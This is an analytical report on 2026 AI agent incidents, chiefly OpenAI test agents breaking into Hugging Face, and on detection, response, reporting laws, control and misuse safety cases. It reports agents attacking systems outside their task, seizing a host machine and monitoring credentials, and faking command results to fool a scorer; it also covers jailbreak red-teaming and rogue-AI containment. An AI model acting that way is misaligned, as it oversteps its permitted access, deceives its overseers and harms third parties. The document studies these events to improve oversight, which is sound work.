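OpenAI got no alert while its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July was about later attacks by agents on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face.

OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to connect its agents to the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. It had also come across the name of OpenAI's software server while investigating. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail of the story. Each company held part of the evidence, and the link became clear only when they compared details, three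 days after OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face.

OpenAI's response on 19 July was much faster than its detection, but the agents got further before responders acted. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In between, agents took full control of a machine beneath their environment and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. An attacker with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring. If so, a safety case could not treat containment and monitoring as independent layers.

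The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends. Three alerts are too few to suggest a pattern, but tests that run through the weekend need staff available to stop them.

Switching off the models took longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack and of models derived from it. Staff then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, which shows that a developer has to locate all its agents before it can switch them all off.

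OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which uses AI to read agents' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for, and no outsider has confirmed it. Staff had also seen three signs of trouble before such an alert would have come, a day or two before 11 July. The alert would have prevented the break-in only if the person on duty had stopped the run, so OpenAI has since written rules on when staff should pause an experiment.

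### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face did better at noticing its break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders spread through its systems over a weekend, and an AI system that sorts its security alerts linked several signals and flagged the compromise.

The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's systems came at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on Monday, according to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The interval was just under 58 hours, in line with the "roughly two and a half days" quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, and much shorter than Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days.

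Hugging Face reacted too slowly to prevent serious harm. The agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level control in several parts of its systems in less than 13 hours. To prevent that, Hugging Face would have had to stop them by early Sunday morning. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, copied credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets its users download.

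Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests the weekend had slowed its response, though Hugging Face did not disclose by how much.

After the attack, Hugging Face staff wanted to use AI models to examine more than 17,000 recorded events and find out what the agents had done. The leading commercial models they tried first refused, because the analysis required submitting real attack commands and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of the days that Hugging Face says such work usually takes.

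The outside investigators who later studied the incident had the same problem. OpenAI's filters obstructed their analysis until OpenAI gave them access to a model without those filters, which they called crucial to their work. Safeguards that make misuse harder can therefore lengthen response time. Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, though it does not see the problem as an argument against safeguards on commercial models. This is good advice for a company with enough computing power, but smaller victims may have to rely on providers agreeing in advance to give verified defenders broader access.

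### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two organisations to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

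Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined it. When agents join an attack this quickly, responders have little time between the first sign and a large operation. Stopping the run on the evening of 8 July would have meant dealing with dozens of agents instead of hundreds.

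The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool an automated scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to the test, but believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not included this check.

The agents' reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. They made no apparent effort to hide that reasoning, so a monitor that read it could have found plenty of evidence. But many of them wanted to falsify the record of their actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts (logs of each agent's actions), the researchers found fake command results. All the examples the researchers noticed were small tests, meant to deceive the scorer, not OpenAI's staff.

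This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different attempts or different logs, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs. The discrepancy matters for any safety case that relies on reading agents' records, because the developer would have to show that it keeps a copy the agents cannot alter.

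Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended together around the start of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified, and that activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. They do not know why the runs ended. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. The two companies' responses were therefore only part of what limited the harm, and the attack might have gone further if those runs had continued.

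### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators would cover, agreed with them on seven questions, and could remove any non-public information from their report. The questions concerned the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned improvements, so no outsider has examined why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, or why there was no alert during the attack.

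Forlini reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. Both periods exclude the events of May, the response on 19 July and the slow shutdown that followed.

The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing they considered important beyond what the report notes.

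The criticism that OpenAI set the terms is strong when applied to OpenAI's response but weaker when applied to the agents. OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers pointed out gaps, it supplied more, for a total of around 1,300. The researchers then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

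People could not read all this material in six days, so the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They checked what they could by hand, but their counts are approximate. A developer investigating a large incident under time pressure would face the same choice between a slow investigation and one that depends on AI.

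### The other cases

Axios reports that two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three organisations during incorrectly configured tests, the earliest in April. One of the models had published a harmful program that ran on 15 systems.

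An incident on 18 June involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government's notification came on 10 September.

| Case | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as the victim | First leak to last recorded action | 2.4 days |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Break-in to OpenAI recognising its role | 9 days |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Break-in to OpenAI's public disclosure | 10 days |
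| Medicare portal | Incident to the government's notification | 84 days |
| Anthropic's models | Earliest test involved to public disclosure | At least 91 days |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because the intervals end at different points. The 84 days in the Medicare case are an upper limit on the detection time, because they include any time spent investigating the incident and deciding whom to tell. Anthropic's 91 days are also an upper limit, and a company has good reasons to secure its systems and contact the victims before it goes public. Reporting laws can shorten the time between recognizing an incident and notifying others, but not the time it takes to notice one.

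Public disclosure is the closest thing to a common endpoint for comparing the two cases. OpenAI took 10 days to reach it and Anthropic took at least 91. But OpenAI had help from the victim, Hugging Face, which had noticed the attack itself, published a description of it and kept records that settled the question on 20 July. A victim with weaker monitoring could not have given that help. A developer's safety case should therefore not count on victims detecting attacks unless the developer knows how well they can do so, and it can't know this for every organisation on the internet.

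Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that the Hugging Face attack may have led other developers to search their records. If so, the evidence had been in those records for weeks or months, undetected until someone decided to search them.

### How far a few cases can be generalised

We cannot estimate from a handful of incidents how often agents break out or how quickly developers usually notice. The public hears only about incidents that someone discovered and then disclosed. Undiscovered incidents are missing, which makes typical detection times look shorter than they are. Incidents that staff stopped at the first alert are mostly missing too, which makes developers look worse at responding than they are.

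OpenAI had four opportunities to act. It made no effective response to the internal team's sighting in May or the alert in June, but took at least some action on the two in July. If staff failed one time in ten, HSE's typical figure for plant operators, and the failures were independent, two or more failures in four opportunities would happen only about 5 percent of the time. But we know about these four opportunities only because the incident ended badly, so they don't show that OpenAI's staff are worse than plant operators. The failures also weren't independent, since the on-call staff in June might have decided differently if the people who saw the message board in May had passed on what they knew.

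The cases at OpenAI and Anthropic also come from testing. OpenAI had switched off protections that it uses in its products, and it reports that those protections would have flagged many of the agents' actions. The nine days are therefore a poor estimate of how long OpenAI would take to notice a similar attack by an agent that a customer was using. But if a developer runs its tests without the monitoring it uses on its products, it cannot cite that monitoring as evidence that the tests are safe.

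Even these few cases show that running agents on its own computers does not guarantee that a developer will notice a large attack by them, and that staff who see agents escaping their controls may not stop the test. To support a claim about how quickly it notices and stops such incidents, a developer would need a log of every alert, including false alarms and incidents that staff ended early, with the times at which someone saw the alert, made a decision and stopped the agents. It could also run unannounced drills in which a test agent breaks a rule outside working hours, such as on a Saturday night.

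## What governments can learn, decide and order

Officials can help stop an AI incident only if someone tells them about it while it is under way. They must also recognise how serious it is, have the legal power to intervene, and know what to switch off. So far, lawmakers have done much more about reporting than about these other requirements.

### Who has to report, and how soon

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of frontier models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a code of practice sets the deadlines in days. Providers may decline to sign the code, but they must then show in another way that they comply with the Act, according to *Frontier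 Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

| Rule | Incident | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | New York State |
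| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | EU AI Office |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | EU AI Office |
| EU code | Other serious harm | 15 days | EU AI Office |

All these reporting deadlines depend on what the company knows. Under SB 53, the deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, and under the EU code, from when it becomes aware that its model was involved. Under a rule worded like the EU code, OpenAI's deadline for reporting the Hugging Face break-in would have run only from 20 July, when staff connected the company's agents to it. The first alert about those agents had come more than three weeks earlier. A company that investigates slowly can therefore meet its deadline and still report long after the incident.

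The attack on Hugging Face can be used to test the deadlines. The agents had administrator-level control in several systems within 13 hours, and their last recorded action came after 58. Suppose the developer had recognised the break-in at once and then used all the time it was allowed. A 24-hour report would have come too late to protect those systems, but 34 hours before the attack ended. A 72-hour report would have come 14 hours after it ended. OpenAI actually took nine days to detect the break-in, so even a 24-hour report would have come about a week after the attack ended.

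Cutting a reporting deadline from 72 hours to 24 saves at most two days and does not shorten the nine days before the reporting period begins. Late reports still let officials warn other developers and find victims who do not know that an agent has been in their systems. But because reporting laws will seldom help to stop the current incident, a safety case should count them as a way to prevent the next one.

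### Which incidents count

A company can also miss the deadline because the law does not treat the event as an incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that SB 53 and the AI Act mostly count an event as an incident only after it has caused harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) counts only if it has led to harm such as death or injury. The developer can see the theft but may never hear of the harm, which happens somewhere else, perhaps months later.

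SB 53's one exception is that a developer has to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if nobody has been hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify. Nobody died or was injured, and the faked command results that outside researchers found were small tests meant to fool an automated scorer. A lawyer could plausibly argue that OpenAI had nothing to report in California.

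Gomez and colleagues propose different criteria for deciding whether an incident needs attention from other countries. The first step is to check that AI contributed to the incident and that no legal exclusion applies. Three kinds of event then automatically qualify, whether or not they have caused harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. This copies the international health rules, under which a single case of smallpox is always reportable. For everything else, officials group incidents that share a cause, then consider how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it is reversible and whether the incident was a near miss.

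They tried the criteria on ten incidents, asking at each step what officials could have known at the time. Under the criteria, five incidents needed international coordination, two needed a lower-level alert, and three needed no international response. Grouping related harms made a large difference. At its peak, the chatbot Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image alone would have scored as a moderate harm, and only the total was severe enough to escalate.

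In one of the three discarded incidents, OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The criteria exclude this incident because AI did not help to cause the shooting. But if the allegation is true, OpenAI detected the warning signs and its response failed. A regulator would want to know that about a company whose safety case relies on response.

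The test also covered only ten incidents, and other assessors might have judged them differently. All ten were notable enough to attract public attention, so the test gives little indication of how many false alarms the criteria would produce in daily use. Gomez and colleagues also left detection time out of the criteria because it describes the monitoring rather than the incident. That is reasonable when deciding what to escalate, but a government could adopt the whole scheme without learning how long its developers take to notice incidents.

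Their best argument for compulsory reporting is that developers can usually see a dangerous event first but have the least reason to tell anyone. Outsiders may be better placed to judge the harm, but they cannot see what caused it.

### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while a company trains or tests AI agents. The document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use this term in official communications, so its use does not mean that the agencies think the systems surpass human beings.

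A law firm's summary in the National Law Review defines the central term, "SI control incident", as an incident in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator limits their task or keeps people in charge. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take the action. If an outsider hijacks an agent by hiding commands in a web page, that is not a control incident, although it may well be a cybersecurity incident.

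In the first hour of an incident, staff may not know whether an agent was hijacked or went astray by itself, and they have to stop it in either case. The distinction is hard to apply then, though it makes sense in a report written afterwards.

| Phase | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Give agents as little access as possible, hold drills, have senior leaders accept the risk before a run starts |
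| Detect | 3 and 4 | Watch agents' reasoning and actions, keep logs out of their reach, set decoys that reveal an escape |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Preserve evidence, stop the affected agents, pause similar ones, cancel credentials |
| Recover | 7 | Check that containment works before restarting |
| Report | 8 to 10 | Tell the victims, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

Several of these practices seem to address what went wrong in July. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after agents had taken over a server, and the agents were soon back on the internet. Under the seventh practice, a developer would replay the incident before running the agents again, to check that the stronger controls would have caught it. The agencies also advise developers to check an investigation's findings with people and with models from a different family. In the Hugging Face investigation, one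 of the two models that took part in the attack did most of the reading.

These practices are voluntary. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which could matter in court or when a company buys insurance. That would give companies a reason to follow them, but it would take years.

The practices are also written for developers, "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", according to CISA (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). They ask developers to notify victims but offer victims little advice, which a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticizes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He counts about 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which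 reached an outside party. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its model had broken into three companies in May. By then, a victim that deletes its logs after 90 days would have had no logs of the break-in left to examine.

His company sells security services, so he has an interest in persuading victims to do more for themselves, but the arithmetic about the logs is still correct. Keeping logs for a year would be a cheap improvement for any organisation that AI agents might reach, and would not depend on the developer's goodwill.

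### What investigators cannot see

In November 2026, NIST published the findings of a workshop it held in May with more than 400 participants. The participants identified gaps in monitoring, containment and forensics, according to ExecutiveGov.

Conventional security tools monitor networks, devices and user accounts. They may not detect that an agent's behaviour has changed, or that it is using a permitted tool for a forbidden purpose. An agent is also harder to contain than an infected laptop, which staff can isolate. It may be working through a dozen connected services at once, so cutting off one machine may leave the rest of its access intact. Participants suggested withdrawing the agent's permissions instead. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce what an agent did, because an AI system may respond differently each time.

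Much of the evidence also belongs to other organizations. The model provider, the cloud company and the reseller may each hold some of the records. A government department that uses an AI agent could discover during an emergency that its contract gives it no right to see them. This is one of the easier gaps to close, since the department can include that right in the contract when it buys the service.

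Workshop participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST plans to revise its main incident response guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. It has set no deadlines.

A lack of visibility can also lead to overreaction. Japan's AI Safety Institute points out that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend a whole system unnecessarily. If the system schedules hospital operations, the suspension itself causes harm.

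### Judging an incident against a safety case

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, has proposed that developers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier system (Ortega, 2025, *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*). This is a safety case restricted to extreme threats such as attacks on the power grid, biological weapons and loss of control. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it.

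Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give meaningful help to a programmer who wants to attack the power grid. If the developer finds a user getting such help, it has to report this, even if the attack failed. Staff only have to compare the event with the claim the company has already written down. They don't have to judge whether the event "could plausibly" lead to a disaster, which is the OECD's test for a serious AI hazard.

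Nuclear regulation works similarly. In 2024, the operator of an American reactor had to report that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of an accident. The report mattered because the plant's safety depended on that structure. If a national security case claimed that staff would stop an escaped agent within an hour, a drill in which they took three hours would also be an incident under Ortega's definition. Treating it as one would give regulators the evidence on response capacity that they currently lack.

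A developer could avoid reports by claiming very little. To close this loophole, Ortega suggests that an agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But people will disagree about what weakens a broad claim, which brings back some of the vagueness he wanted to remove. He leaves the standard of evidence for later work.

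The proposal also covers only systems that a company has released to the public. It would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were still in testing at the time. Ortega notes that developers could also write such cases for internal use, and the events of 2026 are a strong argument for doing so. He does not address how a developer would find incidents, so his 24-hour deadline has the same limitation as the deadlines in existing laws.

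After an incident, Ortega's agency could inspect the model and the company's documents to find the cause, and then require all relevant developers to fix the problem. The closest proposal now before Congress, a bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026, would create a five-member board to investigate major incidents but give it no regulatory power.

### Getting the warning to someone who can act

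*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) looks at what happens inside the government after companies make the reports that the law requires. It divides the problem into detecting a threat, escalating it to senior officials and responding, and works through three imagined emergencies.

In one scenario, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own research tenfold. The safety team asks for a pause, but the leadership refuses for fear of competitors, and the company loses control of the system within days or months. In another, a foreign state steals the weights of such a system with an insider's help. In the last, a company publishes the weights of a model whose safeguards it trusts. A few months later, someone finds a cheap way around those safeguards, and people begin using the model to help them make biological weapons.

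In the first and last of these stories, employees notice the early signs, so Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with researchers at the leading companies, a hotline whose staff understand AI, and government auditors who work inside the companies. Nuclear regulation is again the model for the auditors. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US regulator stationed at least two of its own staff at every nuclear plant.

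Escalation could fail even when officials have good information. A junior official might hear that an AI system has become very good at AI research and not know whom to tell, or a senior official might not understand why that is dangerous. Something similar happened inside OpenAI, where one team's knowledge of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders responsible for incidents. An outside auditor might have passed the information on, but only if the team had thought it worth mentioning.

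Wasil and colleagues present their hypothetical scenarios as plausible, not likely. The scenarios are useful for finding missing phone numbers and unclear responsibilities, but they provide no evidence about how often such emergencies will happen. The paper's description of the law is out of date. In 2024, an executive order by President Biden required developers to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The recommendation to hold regular drills has held up better. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* records two exercises with companies and foreign partners. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an emergency, so it can show whether they know whom to call but not how quickly they can shut anything down.

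### China's emergency system

China has added AI incidents to the emergency system it already uses for floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues explain that the law sets out four phases: authorities prepare for emergencies and try to prevent them, watch for warning signs, respond and rescue people, and rebuild. In February 2025, the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 apply the four phases to companies that offer generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

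A country that builds on an existing system does not have to decide during a crisis who is in charge. But Zhang and colleagues, who wrote the fullest English account, acknowledge that the current rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They propose that developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, which belongs to the first two phases. They say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. The response phase therefore gets the least attention, even in a paper about emergencies. There is also no public evidence of how fast the Chinese authorities could stop a dangerous AI system.

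### Who can order a halt

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that does not comply. These powers were written for products on the European market and would be of little use against a test running inside a company in San Francisco. The procedure also allows the Commission to hold discussions with the provider before acting.

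California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but the law gives no official the power to stop a model. The federal practices of October 2026 leave that decision to the company. To get a model switched off quickly, American officials would have to persuade its developer or look for a power that Congress created for another purpose.

Governments can respond faster when they already have the authority to act. Ortega recounts that on 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration closed American airspace within about an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. It already had the power to do this, and its controllers were in radio contact with the aircraft. Officials took longer when they first had to work out what was happening. The Soviet authorities evacuated the town nearest to Chernobyl after 36 hours, and the governor of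 Pennsylvania announced a partial evacuation around Three Mile Island after about 56. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents had held administrator-level control for almost a day by the 36-hour mark.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that in the first 48 hours of an emergency, the government should halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights and bring together the relevant experts. These steps are sensible, but officials could not take them unless Congress had settled beforehand who may give the order, on what evidence, and how a company can appeal. Without a right of appeal, one mistaken official could shut down a service that millions of people use. But if the appeal had to be decided before the order took effect, the government could not act within 48 hours.

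### What anyone can switch off

A model is easiest to stop when it runs only on its developer's computers. The developer can stop it, and if the developer refuses, the company that supplies the computers or the electricity can. Someone still has to find every copy, which took OpenAI ten days in July.

Once a model's weights have been stolen or published, a government can't get them back by giving orders to the developer. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and the developer won't see what it does. A safety case for an open-weight model therefore can't rely on a plan to switch it off. For the same reason, Wasil and colleagues focus almost entirely on prevention in these scenarios, such as better security and government review before a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model.

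The hardest case is a capable AI system that has copied itself to computers around the world and resists removal. No one has seen this happen. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND examined three drastic remedies: setting off nuclear explosions in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI systems to fight the rogue one. He concluded that existing tools might not work against an AI that had spread worldwide.

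An electromagnetic pulse would knock out power grids and hospitals over a huge area, but a well-shielded data centre might survive. The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks with different owners and has no master switch. Shutting it down would also cut off the people trying to respond, and the AI system's copies would still be there when service returned. An AI system built to hunt another one would have to be capable enough to defeat it, and its builders would have to be sure they could control it.

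All this makes earlier steps more valuable, but researchers have done little work on what to do once prevention has failed. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for that stage, which covers containing the system, neutralising the threat, and making infrastructure and institutions more resilient. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), also at RAND, call for emergency protocols in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They define loss of control more broadly than Gruetzemacher, who concentrates on systems outside anyone's control. Their definition includes any failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, if that failure could lead to catastrophe. OpenAI could still switch off its agents in July, so the attack on Hugging Face was at most a loss of control in the broader sense. Plans for a system that can still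 be switched off may be useless against one outside anyone's control, and a government should know which it has prepared for.

### Sorting real emergencies from false alarms

A government that lowers the threshold for reporting will receive more reports, most of them about minor events. Suppose an agency gets 1,000 reports a year, of which ten are real emergencies. Its staff recognise nine of the ten and wrongly rate 5 percent of the others as urgent. Only nine of the roughly 59 reports they rate as urgent are then real emergencies. If officials order a halt every time, they will usually be wrong and companies will soon resist, but if they first investigate each report for a week, they will be too late to respond to a fast attack.

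A better approach is to require stronger evidence for more disruptive actions. Officials could act on weak evidence when asking for a brief pause in a test, because a pause disrupts little, and demand much stronger evidence before taking a widely used product offline. Judging the evidence requires people who can read an agent's logs and argue with the developer's engineers at short notice. They are scarce, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. CISA, which would receive many of the reports, has been shrinking.

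Officials would also rely mostly on what the company tells them. In July, even OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until it compared notes with Hugging Face. A regulator who asked OpenAI on 12 July whether anything was wrong could have received an honest but mistaken answer. Auditors inside the company would help, as would reports from victims, which reach the government without going through the company. In two of the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues examined, Russian military intelligence was linked to campaigns that used AI to spread propaganda. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the pattern, which the AI developers' own records would not have revealed even if the companies had pooled them.

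### Incidents that cross borders

Reporting an incident to California does not alert the victim's government. The clearest example is the breach of Australia's health insurance portal, where OpenAI's notification came 84 days later. No treaty requires governments to tell each other about AI incidents the way they must notify WHO of dangerous outbreaks. Such a treaty could build on the criteria that Gomez and colleagues propose, but governments would have to agree on what counts as severe, and they might want to exclude their own military and intelligence systems.

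Stopping an incident abroad is harder than reporting it. If an agent is running on rented computers in another country, American officials have to ask that country's authorities or the company that owns the computers to shut it down. The recipients may have only the word of a foreign government, which is itself relying on the developer. They also have to consider that the request might be a pretext for shutting down a rival's data centre. Governments could agree in advance on whom to call and what evidence to send, then practise by finding and stopping a harmless test agent in another country.

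## Response time in a safety case against AI misuse

When people misuse an AI model that is already on the market, officials usually have to rely on its developer to intervene, so the safety case has to show how quickly the developer would act. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents such an argument for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm.

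The developer's own tests show that the assistant would give meaningful help with misuse if it answered every request. Because the developer cannot argue that the assistant lacks the ability, its argument relies on safeguards, which are measures that make harmful help harder to obtain. The worst threat to these safeguards is a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that makes the assistant answer harmful requests as if it had none.

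### What the developer claims

The top claim is that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, such as a number of deaths or a sum of financial damage per year. To support it, the developer first claims that the assistant could add that much harm only by helping novices along one known route, such as writing a computer virus. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The calculation leaves out skilled criminals and states, so the developer needs other evidence that the assistant would not help them much.

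The developer then claims that its safeguards keep the added harm from novices below the limit, provided staff follow certain procedures. One procedure is to correct the deployment within a month when the risk rises. Finally, the developer claims it will keep the safeguards in place for as long as it offers the assistant.

The imaginary developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers (smaller AI models that look for dangerous content) on requests and answers. It also checks users' identities and bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice to buy. Every 24 hours, it retrains its models to block the jailbreaks it has learned about.

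### Measuring the effort to get past safeguards

Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps that lead to harm. A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results are plotted as a curve of the number of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer combines these curves and extends them to longer times.

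Bans would constantly interrupt red-teaming, so the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which determines how much time to add. Experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the team could not try.

Patching needs a similar adjustment. A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next daily update, which would make patching look useless. A real novice would spend most of the day on other work, and the experts in the example judge that answers beyond the first three each day would not help the novice. During the test, the developer therefore updates its safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

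Clymer and colleagues want the test to err toward overstating the risk. The red team should be more skilled than novices and should earn more when it succeeds. Its members should hold no shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer not to delay a release. They are also allowed to start with the easiest requests, although a real novice would need answers in a particular order. Even so, the users of a popular assistant vastly outnumber any red team, and some will try things the red team did not, so the developer has to keep testing after release.

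### From effort to expected harm

The red team's curves show how much longer a harmful project would take. Clymer and colleagues convert this into expected harm with what they call an uplift model. They use T for both the time a novice invests and the limit on risk, so the limit appears here as L.

| Symbol | Meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A_none, A_pre, A_post | No assistant, the assistant without safeguards, the assistant with safeguards | The situations to compare |
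| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts |
| D | Expected harm from one successful attempt | Experts |
| T, f_T(t) | Time a novice invests in an attempt, and its probability density | Experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Experts |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t without safeguards | Experts, from capability tests |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with safeguards | Calculation |
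| r | Number of requests fulfilled | Varies |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per unit of time without safeguards | Experts, from capability tests |
| E(r), f_E,r | Time needed to evade safeguards for r requests, and its probability density | Red team |
| R(A) | Expected harm per year in situation A | Calculation |
| U(A_post) | Uplift, the expected harm that the safeguarded assistant adds per year | Calculation |
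| L | Highest acceptable uplift | Developer |

The model has four equations:

U(A_post) = R(A_post) − R(A_none)

R(A_none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R(A_post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

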